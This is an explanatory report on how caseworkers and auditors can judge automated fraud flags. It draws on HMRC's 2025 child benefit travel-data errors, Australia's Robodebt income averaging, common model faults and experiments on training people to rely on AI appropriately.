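| Kupfer and colleagues | 93 people, mostly students | Warning about errors | Basic instructions | More checking on some measures; selections no better |
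| Kupfer and colleagues | The same 93 people | Notice of responsibility | Basic instructions | No significant change |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Accountability for performance | Pilots not held accountable | No significant change |

None of these results shows that training reduced only the acceptance of wrong advice. Skitka did not report whether students who had learned about errors also rejected more correct directives. Bahner and colleagues counted the wrong diagnoses students accepted, but not the correct ones they refused. Kupfer and colleagues' score combined applicants the dashboard had rated correctly with those it had rated incorrectly. Reichenbach and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. After an early failure, their students checked correct diagnoses more fully without taking significantly longer to decide, but this does not show that they accepted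 those diagnoses.

This gap in the evidence matters most when a system is usually right. In Skitka's first experiment, the monitor handled 88 events correctly and gave six wrong directives. The lesson about errors prevented an average of 1.25 wrong responses. If a system gave 88 correct directives and six wrong ones, the lesson would do more harm than good if it also made students mishandle two of the correct ones, assuming all errors are equally serious.

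The balance is very different at the benefit agency in the opening example, where wrong flags outnumber correct ones by about six to one. A general increase in distrust there would prevent many more wrong refusals than it would add missed frauds, though a missed fraud might cost the agency more. The same course could therefore improve decisions in one office and worsen them in another. Reviewers need to know their system's precision to decide how much distrust is reasonable. To judge a particular flag, they also need to know which records produced it and how those records could be wrong.

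## Teaching reviewers where the data come from

A reviewer who knows where a flag's data came from can work out which cases the flag is likely to get wrong. In the earlier example of a housing benefit claimant who also seems to be on a council's payroll, six questions about the data's origin would help the reviewer decide how far to trust the match.

- **Who recorded the data, and why?** The council keeps a payroll so that it can pay people. It has little reason to correct the address of someone who has left.
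- **What event does a record stand for?** An entry shows a payment, which could be back pay or a pension rather than wages from a current job.
- **What is missing?** A council's payroll does not cover self-employment or work for anyone else.
- **How did the software match the records?** A shared name and birthday are weaker evidence than a shared National Insurance number, which identifies one person in the British tax and benefit systems.
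- **How old are the records?** The claimant may have lost the job before claiming.
- **What has changed since the agency tested the flag?** Test results may no longer apply if the agency has changed the data, the checks or the staff.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) had trouble with most of these questions in 2025, when it suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because travel data suggested that they had left the country. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

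### Records that carry this knowledge

A datasheet describes a whole dataset, including why it was created, what it contains, and how the data were collected and processed. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 for data used in machine learning. A reviewer could learn from a datasheet that a source leaves out ferry passengers, but not whether a particular claimant took a ferry.

Data lineage is a record of how data moved from their source through each copy, merger and calculation. A reviewer can use it to trace a surprising value back to the original entries. For example, a claimant's "14-month absence" might turn out to be the gap between two flights.

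*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes keeping such records for the whole chain of a decision, including who supplied the data, how the system was configured and what staff did. The records would also cover the decision's consequences, so an agency that discovers a faulty source can find the other cases it affected. Such a record could have helped HMRC, which sent a much longer form to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but could not tell auditors how many people received it because the data were hard to extract. The paper argues for the idea but does not test whether it helps reviewers.

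Public documents about data sharing are often written for purposes other than teaching reviewers where the data come from. HMRC (2024) published its agreement with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, quotes the agreement's aim as identifying customers "who have left the UK without return within a specific period". The travel data could show only that the Home Office had found no return journey. *HMRC 'Customer Abroad'* (2025), the scheme's public entry in the Digital Economy Act register, includes a commitment to share the "minimum data items" needed but does not list them.

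Caseworkers are more likely to use a few relevant facts shown next to the flag. For a travel match, these might read: "Outward flight booked for 3 May 2024. No return flight found. The passenger may not have boarded. Ferries, trains and Irish airports not covered." The caseworker would then know to ask the claimant whether they travelled and how they came back.

### What the travel data recorded

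About 6.9 million families receive child benefit. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit.

To find claimants who had moved abroad, HMRC sent their details to the Home Office, which compared them with its travel data and identified those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The data came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, which carriers must supply before a journey. An entry therefore records an intended journey, and it stays in the data even if the passenger misses the flight. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a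 woman who did not board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and who later lost her child benefit.

Many return journeys were also missing. The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and its data on arrivals were not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The pilot and the first rollout used only flight data, so a person who flew out and came back by ferry or train could appear to have stayed abroad. The same could happen to residents of Northern Ireland who flew home to an airport in the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border.

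HMRC knew the data's main limits before it started, because the Home Office had advised that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. So officials had asked what the records stood for and what was missing. The scheme's managers could act on the answers by adding other travel data, as they did for ferries and the Channel Tunnel in December 2025, or by requiring a second source of evidence before stopping anyone's payments.

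### The 2024 pilot

The pilot used payroll records as that second source. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches. It removed 79 after simple checks, for instance because the claimant had died. Experienced compliance staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax, for signs that claimants had worked in the UK during or after their supposed absence. They removed another 527, or 12% of the original matches.

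HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 cases, suspended payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. It found 2,245 claimants ineligible. That is 61% of the enquiries and 54% of all the matches investigated, including the 527 removed by the payroll check.

Staff also needed some knowledge of where payroll data come from to do the payroll check. They had to allow for gaps in payments, foreign employers and occupational pensions, which people can draw while living abroad. A company director's entry was also weaker evidence of living in the UK than an ordinary employee's. Even experienced staff using this check found only 27% of the eligible claimants among the matches, partly because PAYE does not cover self-employed people. The other 1,411 eligible claimants had their payments suspended.

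The pilot results also showed that the system was wrong more often in Northern Ireland. It flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. That is an error rate of 78%, compared with 46% for the whole pilot, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, nevertheless suggested at a hearing published as the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) that there may have been too few Northern Irish cases for the problem to become apparent. HMRC's analysts could have found it by asking which return routes were missing and then splitting the results by where claimants lived.

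### What changed in the rollout

HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for temporary staff to do at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told the Treasury Committee that the aim was to "streamline" the process, while the National Audit Office reports that staffing was the main reason for the change.

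Asking what had changed since testing would have exposed this fault. The pilot's 61% figure applied to matches that experienced staff had already filtered, but the rollout skipped that filtering. The people at the workshop could have kept the check, but no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme and nobody formally assessed the risk. A cross-government board that reviews data sharing recommended the wider rollout without knowing about the change. HMRC considered the change an internal matter outside the board's remit. The board later told the National Audit Office that it would expect agencies to report major changes after a pilot.

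Caseworkers had little chance of correcting the mistake. HMRC says a member of staff decided each suspension, but the payroll evidence that could have contradicted a match came into the process later. Without that evidence, most of these errors would hardly count as automation bias.

The temporary staff could learn at least part of the missing skill. At the end of October HMRC trained them to do a simplified payroll check, and by mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments as a result. This is encouraging, but it was not a test of the training. The check was less rigorous than the pilot's and favoured claimants, so it may have let some ineligible people through.

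The second fault was the age of the data. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout looked back five years. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The proportion of claimants matched stayed about the same, so it gave HMRC no warning. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the supposed absence. The Detail reports that some parents received letters about holidays up to three years earlier.

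A caseworker who had learned that the pilot covered 12 months could have noticed that those dates were too old. But only HMRC's managers and the Home Office could correct the matching. Teaching caseworkers where data come from will therefore achieve little unless they can report a suspected data fault to someone who can stop new enquiries.

HMRC had time to catch these problems. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and was opening more than 5,000 a week by late October. The simplified payroll check cleared 22% of cases across the whole rollout, so HMRC could have expected a check of 100 early cases to find about 22 people who appeared to be working in the UK.

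Overall, HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the drop to a decision in the autumn to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If that is right, some people who had left the UK may have kept their benefit. The longer look-back may also have added more people who had since returned, and the published figures do not separate these two possible causes. Moving the payroll check does not directly explain the drop, because both percentages include the matches that the check removed.

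### How many eligible families lost payments

Published counts of families whose Child Benefit was wrongly suspended range from fewer than 4,000 to more than 17,000, but they come from different dates and count different things. HMRC's figures for March are in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament. The latest figures are in a September letter from Marks (2026).

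| Date of count | Eligible claimants | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 | Treasury Committee | Early count, later revised to about 2,500 |
| 31 December 2025 | 17,048 | Treasury Committee | Later revised to about 12,800 |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | Beyond the Vote | Corrected count, with about 500 enquiries open |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | National Audit Office | 8,829 confirmed after an enquiry and 5,327 cleared by the payroll check |
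| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | Marks | Nearly final count, with about 100 enquiries open |

The early totals were too high because HMRC misunderstood its own records and included cases that it had screened but never opened. The National Audit Office's press release gives a much lower figure than its report does, "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants". This appears to be the 8,829 without the 5,327 people whose payments had also stopped before the payroll check cleared them. The July figure of 14,400 is the best available count of eligible claimants who temporarily lost payments.

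Counts of ineligible claimants differ for another reason. For April 2026, the National Audit Office gives 9,010 and Marks about 9,500. Nearly all of the gap comes from 507 cases that the auditors treated as unresolved because HMRC had reopened them after claimants challenged its decision. By late July the count was about 9,300.

Even these decisions may be wrong. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 enquiries were still open because the claimants had not replied to calls or letters, and that HMRC considered them to have left the country. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants then rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Many of these decisions are therefore probably based on a lack of reply, which can also happen when a letter goes astray. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports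 that claimants in the pilot overturned around 14% of the decisions against them on appeal.

### Savings and corrections

HMRC estimates that the scheme still saved £15 million in the pilot and £60 million in the first rollout, although it had expected £128 million in the first year. It originally forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3. Marks now expects the long-term savings to be lower. These estimates do not count the income that eligible families lost or the work of finding bank statements, travel tickets and letters from schools and doctors. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

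HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and started again in March 2026 with several changes:

- Staff check payroll records before they contact anyone.
- The matching includes journeys by sea and through the Channel Tunnel.
- HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to the Republic of Ireland, and claims for children born after the absence.
- Claimants have a month to respond before HMRC suspends their payments.

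The first three changes correct known faults in the data. The fourth protects people from faults nobody has found yet, because a wrongly flagged claimant can explain the flag before losing any money.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But only the 39% figure includes people whom the payroll check cleared at the start. Without those 5,327 people, it would be about 51%, so the comparison is not yet evidence that the other changes have made the flags more precise. The new figure may still rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout.

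HMRC is also considering a longer look-back again, this time deliberately, to recover some of the lost savings. Marks says HMRC would exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began and avoid investigating people twice for the same risk. A new pilot could show whether older absences produce more wrong flags if HMRC reports the results by the age of the absence.

### Telling people about training data

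The travel flag came from a data match, so it had no training data. When a flag comes from a trained model, reviewers also need to know about the past cases the model learned from. Researchers have tested how people react to this information, mostly by measuring their trust.

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed explanations that describe a system's training data to its users, and studied how people reacted to them in four scenarios. They found that the explanations could change how trustworthy people considered a system and help them assess its fairness. This is a reason to provide the information, but a change in trust is not always an improvement. A reviewer may trust a system more because its data sound impressive, or less because any list of limitations sounds alarming.

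In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested whether the quality of training labels affected 430 people's trust in a classification system. Some learned that the system's training images were labelled accurately, and others that they were labelled poorly. Accurate labelling made the training data seem more credible, which increased people's trust in the system. This did not happen when they saw the system make racially biased predictions. Seeing how the system performed apparently influenced people more than a good description of its data.

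People may also fail to see a problem in data they can inspect. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and colleagues showed people training images for a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the unhappy ones mostly Black. Most participants did not notice the bias, and were more likely to suspect it after seeing the system perform worse for one group. An agency should therefore tell caseworkers what is wrong with the data and which cases the fault affects, rather than expect them to find faults by looking through sample records.

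These three studies measured people's opinions of a system or whether they noticed bias, but not whether they then judged individual cases more accurately. The experiment with auditors who inherited a colleague's charts does not settle this either, because its memo combined facts about the data with a description of the colleague's effort.

The child benefit figures show why trust and accuracy have to be measured separately. In the first rollout, 82 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland (10%) were ineligible, compared with about 40% elsewhere. A general warning that travel data are unreliable would make caseworkers doubt all the flags, including the many correct ones. A lesson about return journeys through Ireland should make them doubt the Northern Irish flags much more, while hardly changing their view of the rest. Their decisions would improve, though their average trust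 in the flags might barely change.

HMRC could test this with its closed cases by explaining the gaps in the travel data to only one of two groups of caseworkers, then comparing how each group handles the same correct and wrong flags. It would have to leave out cases it decided only because the claimant never replied, since nobody knows whether those flags were right.

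## Teaching reviewers how features and models go wrong

Correct records can still lead to a wrong flag. The features that software builds from those records, and the models that use those features, tend to go wrong in a few recognisable ways that reviewers can learn to spot. Reviewers can do some of the checks with only a pocket calculator.

### Income that nobody earned

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on one badly designed feature. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people it had overpaid because they under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it took a person's employment income for the year from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's fortnights and compared that average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person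 had to show that the declaration was right or face a demand for repayment.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 in each of thirteen fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other thirteen on benefits. The tax record correctly shows $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight over the year.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $1,000 | $500 |
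| 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $500 |

This person truthfully declared no earnings while on benefit, but the averages suggest $6,500 of hidden income. Under a simplified rule that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the department would demand $200 for each of the thirteen fortnights, or $2,600 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, who challenged the scheme in court in 2019, had a debt of this kind. She had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit, but the department averaged her earnings over the whole year. Uneven earnings like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the public inquiry into the scheme, writes on Austaxpolicy that no more than 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year, and that the share was under 3% among young people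 on benefit.

Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so that they got help when they had little or no income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

Extracts from the inquiry's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describe people who logged on and confirmed their annual income without any warning that the software would then average it. The annual figures were correct, so checking the raw data would not have revealed the error. To catch it, a reviewer has to compare the feature with what it is supposed to measure, which here is income in a particular fortnight.

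Before Robodebt, compliance officers read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details of payments. Robodebt removed most of that work, so automation bias among reviewers does not explain most of its mistakes. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to calculate the debts of 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through its online system.

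Glenn (2017) examined the software's rules in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government agencies. He was still satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". He knew that averaging overstated some debts, and recommended clearer letters. But averaging assumed that earnings were level, which that information didn't show. He also noted that about 20% of cases ended without a debt, much as they had under the old manual reviews. That comparison couldn't expose the fault, because a debt calculated by averaging still counted as a debt.

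In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged tax data could not, "without more", show that someone had received too much, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

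The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems. Anyone could have found the flaw in the scheme's income-averaging rule by testing it on a person who had worked for only six months of the year.

### Proxies and leaks

A feature can also carry information that the agency did not intend to use. A proxy is a feature that partly stands in for another characteristic, often a legally protected one such as ethnicity.

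Suppose an agency removes country of birth from its model but keeps a feature that records whether a claimant has foreign identity documents. Of its 10,000 claimants, 1,000 were born abroad, and 600 of them have such documents. So do 450 of the 9,000 born in the country. People born abroad are 10% of all claimants but 57% of those with foreign documents. If the model gives claimants with foreign documents higher risk scores, most of the people affected will have been born abroad.

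A reviewer with one file sees only a genuine foreign document, which may look like a reason for the flag. Someone has to count flags by group to see the pattern. An auditor who can submit test cases to the model can also change only the document's origin and see whether the score changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors of AI systems should always have at least this kind of access, which does not require the owner to reveal the model's inner workings. The test would show whether the feature affects the score, but not whether the agency is justified in using it. Some proxies do predict errors, and the objection to those is legal or moral.

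Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that the agency would not have until after the decision. Suppose one feature counts interviews with the claimant. In the closed cases used for training, investigators had interviewed 90% of the people they found to have committed fraud and 2% of everyone else, so the feature predicts fraud well in tests on old cases. But nobody has interviewed new claimants yet, so the count is zero for every new claim and the model loses its best predictor. For each input, a reviewer can ask whether the agency could have known it on the day the software flagged the claim.

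Some leaks are harder to spot. For example, if the model uses a colleague's note of suspicion as an input, the flag partly reflects that colleague's opinion. A reviewer who treats the note and the flag as independent evidence counts the same suspicion twice.

### A difference created by auditing

Labels become skewed when an agency audits a larger share of cases in some places than in others. Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 10,000 cases, 2% of which contain an error. The agency audits a random 40% of cases in the northern district and 10% in the southern one, and its auditors find every error in the cases they check.

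| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 200 | 200 |
| Cases audited | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 80 | 20 |
| Errors found as a share of all cases | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Errors found as a share of audited cases | 2% | 2% |

If the agency labels every unaudited case as clean, the model learns that a northern case is four times as likely to contain an error as a southern one. This false difference can persist if the agency uses the model's estimates to allocate audits. Suppose it divides next year's 5,000 audits four to one, in line with those estimates. The north again gets 4,000 and the south 1,000, and the auditors again find 80 errors in the north and 20 in the south.

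Judging by the last row of the table, training the model only on audited cases would solve the problem here, but it stops working if reviewers confirm wrong flags. Suppose reviewers in the north see higher scores and wrongly record an error in 2% of the 3,920 clean cases they audit, while reviewers in the south make no such mistakes. The north now has 158 recorded errors, nearly eight times as many as the south. Even among audited cases, its recorded error rate is almost 4%, compared with 2% in the south. An analyst cannot remove this difference using the agency's records alone, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of cases without seeing the scores.

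Australia had checked its cases unevenly too. Before Robodebt, the department found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year between tax records and declared earnings, and investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. Those results were a poor guide to the rest. The Royal Commission thought the scheme's designers had assumed the other mismatches must also involve large debts, when the reviewed files had probably already yielded most of the money.

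### What a score means

Agencies often choose a threshold based on how many cases their staff can handle. If the threshold is 0.70, a claim that scores 0.71 gets a flag and one that scores 0.69 does not, although their scores are almost the same.

Moving the threshold also changes how much a flag is worth. Suppose an agency has checked all its high-scoring claims and found the following.

| Score | Claims | Improper claims | Share improper |
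|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

At a threshold of 0.70, precision is 30%. If the agency hires more reviewers and lowers the threshold to 0.50, precision falls to 500 out of 3,000, or about 17%. The claims and the model haven't changed, but reviewers who trust the flags as much as they did before will now trust them too much.

These scores are also badly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.70 have the problem. Here, even among all claims that scored 0.70 or more, only 30% are improper. The scores are still useful for ranking, because claims in the top band are improper three times as often as those in the next. But a reviewer who reads 0.70 as a 70% chance will greatly overestimate the risk. The Douglas County caseworkers made a similar mistake when they read the middle of their scale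 as a 50% chance.

A table of past results by score, like the one above, would help reviewers more than a lecture on calibration. It would also stop them from reading too much into individual mistakes, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in three out of ten cases that it scores 0.70.

### Changed circumstances and unfamiliar cases

A model can also become less accurate when the world changes after its training, which is called drift. Suppose a model flags sudden falls in reported income. In a normal month it flags 100 claims, of which 20 are improper. Then a factory closes, and 500 of its former workers honestly report that their income has fallen. The model now flags 600 claims, and if still only 20 are improper, its precision has dropped from 20% to about 3%.

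Reviewers may notice this before the agency's analysts do. They see the same employer's name in one file after another, while the analysts may have to wait months for cases to close.

Sometimes a case is unlike anything in the training data. If a model was trained only on employees with one job, it has little basis for scoring a foster carer or someone who has just received five years of back pay. The software will still produce a score, perhaps to two decimal places. A reviewer can recognise the problem from the file only if the agency has explained which kinds of people the training data covered.

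### Why a list of reasons does not prove a flag right

Some systems list the features that contributed most to a score, so reviewers know what to check. The list can describe the model's calculation accurately and still support a wrong flag. For the worker in the Robodebt example, an accurate explanation would be "undeclared income of $500 a fortnight", because the software would have raised the flag for that reason even though the worker had no such income.

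An influential feature can also be hard to interpret. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) describes a model that detects fake hotel reviews partly by the word "Chicago". People who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. This pattern does appear in the data, but honest guests also name the city. Someone who sees the word highlighted without knowing why it matters can hardly judge whether it should count against a particular review.

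*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work and reports that, in experiments, AI explanations have often failed to improve people's decisions and have sometimes made them worse. One suggested reason is that checking an explanation can take more effort than it seems to be worth. Another is that many explanations give people no way to verify the answer. An explanation that named the missing payslip would be more useful to a benefit reviewer than one that gave "income" a weight of 0.4.

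### What one file can show

| Fault | Evidence in one case file | Evidence across many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading calculation | Payslips contradict the feature | How often the two disagree |
| Proxy | Usually none | Flag rates and precision by group |
| Leakage | An input repeats someone's earlier suspicion | Accuracy collapses on new cases |
| Uneven auditing | None | Audit rates by district, and results of random audits |
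| Changed threshold | The score is only just high enough for a flag | Precision before and after the change |
| Poor calibration | None | Share of improper cases at each score |
| Drift | A recent event explains the flag | Precision falls over time |
| Unfamiliar case | The training data did not cover the person's circumstances | Precision for similar people |

Caseworkers can act on the middle column during an ordinary review. The last column is for auditors examining a whole system, who need data that caseworkers seldom see. A caseworker who suspects a proxy after reading a few files can't confirm it alone and should be able to ask an analyst for the figures.

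### Tutorials on fake reviews

A reviewer can know the common faults without knowing which of them a particular model has. A more specific course would teach people how one model behaves before they work with it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) makes the case for this in a discussion of cancer diagnosis, on the grounds that someone who starts with a more accurate picture of the task can better evaluate each prediction.

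Lai and colleagues tested such tutorials with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers had to distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones that other people had been paid to write. Some first read guidelines drawn from research, for example that real reviews contain more detail about the room's layout and location. Others practised on examples, and after each answer saw the correct label and the words that had most influenced the model.

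Workers did better after every type of tutorial than without one, and for two types the difference was statistically significant. Without further help, they still scored only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and above 85% for the models. With help from a model during the task, such as highlighted words, workers who had taken a tutorial scored above 70%. But the best results were no better than in an earlier experiment without tutorials.

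Explanations from a simple model that scored 86.3% also helped people more than those from a complex model that scored 90.9%. An agency that expects its staff to learn a model's patterns may therefore have reason to accept a simpler, slightly less accurate model.

This task resembles fraud detection more than most laboratory tasks do, because people are poor at it and the useful patterns are not obvious. But overall accuracy does not show whether the workers became better at rejecting the model's wrong answers.

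### Telling people where a model fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short warnings about a model's weak spots. In the study, 225 Mechanical Turk workers detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, and each judged 30 items. Some worked without AI, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and others saw the same answers with a note on ten of the items. One such note said the model was 20% accurate for items of that type.

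The researchers had made the AI wrong on seven of those ten items and on only one of the other 20. Workers who had the notes did significantly better than those without AI on fake reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90% accuracy. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any of the three tasks than that of workers who had the AI without notes.

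The notes clearly helped with two similar woodpeckers. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than workers with no AI. The notes removed this harm, since people could tell the birds apart once they knew to look for themselves.

With fake reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the items they described. Workers knew that the AI was usually wrong about reviews with many exclamation marks, but not how to judge those reviews themselves. The AI was right about only 20% of them, so reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. A warning may therefore need to include the next step. For example, "This match is often wrong for people with two jobs" is more useful to a caseworker if it is followed by "ask for both payslips".

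Cabrera and colleagues also think the notes led workers to rely more on the AI for items without a note. This is uncertain, because they report no significant difference from workers who had the AI alone. It would matter to an agency because reviewers might take the absence of a warning as a guarantee, much as people take the absence of a flag. The notes did not change how much workers said they trusted the AI.

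### Practising when to rely on a model

Mozannar and colleagues went further and used software to work out what to teach. It compared people's answers with an AI's to find groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group. In an earlier study, the researchers had asked people to describe such groups themselves, and only half did so accurately.

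In the new experiment, participants recruited through Prolific looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. Each lesson began with a practice image, after which participants learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then received a description of the group the image came from, advice on whether to trust the AI there, and the accuracy of people and of the AI for that group. Participants later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Each condition had 50 participants.

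| Condition | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after simpler practice | 80.4% |
| People with AI, after the full lessons | 82.6% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). All participants had already read a summary of the AI's accuracy, including that it was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. The lessons therefore improved accuracy beyond what the statistics alone achieved.

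The researchers argue that the gain did not come from practice alone, because the simpler version brought no significant improvement. But the two versions were only 2.2 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experiment is better evidence for practice with feedback than for the rules.

A second task used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The lessons had no effect, with taught participants scoring 74.4% with the AI and untaught participants 75.0%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little to gain because the AI was much better than people at this task, and that its explanations often already included statements of uncertainty. People who received advice on when to trust the AI, but no lessons, scored only 69.8% and took longer, though the drop in score was not significant after correction.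 An agency that adds such advice to every flag should check that it helps reviewers and doesn't just give them more to read.

### Whether auditors would benefit

All three teams tested online workers, not auditors or caseworkers. The workers had little at stake, though Mozannar and colleagues paid some of theirs a $2 bonus for good performance. Auditors can ask for more evidence, which the workers could not, so a warning might help auditors more than it helped people who had only a hotel review to read. But auditors may already know many of a system's weak spots, as people knew the satellite images, so a lesson might add little.

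These lessons also need cases with known answers. A laboratory can check whether a photograph contains a traffic light, but a benefit agency often has only its reviewers' past decisions to check against. If reviewers confirmed many wrong flags in one district, lessons built on those decisions would teach new staff to trust the model most in that district.

HMRC has better material for a first lesson because it followed up its travel matches with enquiries. Caseworkers could practise on closed cases with reliable outcomes, some from Northern Ireland and some from elsewhere, and see the result after each one. For the Northern Irish cases, they should be told specifically to ask whether the family flew home through Dublin.

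## Training programmes and legal duties for auditors

Auditors can take many courses on AI, but most teach them to use AI tools or to audit AI systems. Deciding whether a particular flag is right is a different skill. An auditor who writes good prompts can quickly summarise 500 contracts, and one who has learned to audit models can discover that a benefit agency flags too many older claimants, but neither has necessarily practised deciding whether a payment flagged as a duplicate really is one. Public descriptions of the main programmes mention no such practice, and none reports whether auditors made better decisions after the training.

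Several laws and professional standards require organisations to train reviewers or choose competent ones, but none sets a limit on how often a competent reviewer may accept a wrong flag.

### A shared guide for public auditors

The supreme audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper on how to audit machine learning models, which derive their rules from data. Brazil's audit institution has since joined them. According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's audit office, the paper draws on pilot audits of AI, earlier audits of ordinary software projects and published research. It includes a catalogue of risks and suggested tests, and comes with a spreadsheet tool that auditors can use to make a questionnaire for a particular audit.

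Many of the questions need no mathematics. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal for the model and who will maintain it once the outside consultants leave. Other questions are more technical. If developers test a model on the data they trained it on, its results will look better than they will be on new cases, so the auditor has to find out which records the developers used at each step.

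The institutions differ on how much auditors need to know. Beckstrom, the chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office, thinks they do not necessarily need specialised knowledge of models, provided that the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from Britain's National Audit Office, expects auditors to understand common coding languages, the basics of cloud computing and the general principles of machine learning. The knowledge required probably depends on the test, because auditors can request an agency's documents without being able to code, but they need to code to rerun the model and check its results. Agencies with poor documentation are therefore the hardest for a generalist to audit.

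The latest version of the catalogue, the NAO's *AI auditing tool*, covers a system's whole life, from governance, data quality and model development to pre-launch testing, control of later changes and monitoring in live use. HMRC's child benefit scheme did not use a trained model, but an auditor with this catalogue would still have had good reason to ask what HMRC changed after the pilot.

An audit based on the catalogue examines a system's controls. It could show that an agency has never measured the precision of its flags, but it gives auditors no practice in judging individual cases.

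### Courses for audit institutions

The National Audit Office of Estonia (2026) launched a free online course in April called "Auditing AI in the Public Sector". Ten other supreme audit institutions helped to develop it, including those of India, Israel and the United States. It has four modules:

- The first introduces AI, its regulation and its uses in government, and explains the role of human oversight.
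- The second deals with attacks on AI systems, data governance, information security and privacy.
- The third teaches auditors how to examine an AI system's governance, risk management and cybersecurity, and how to audit models and algorithms.
- The fourth covers new trends and how to keep one's knowledge up to date.

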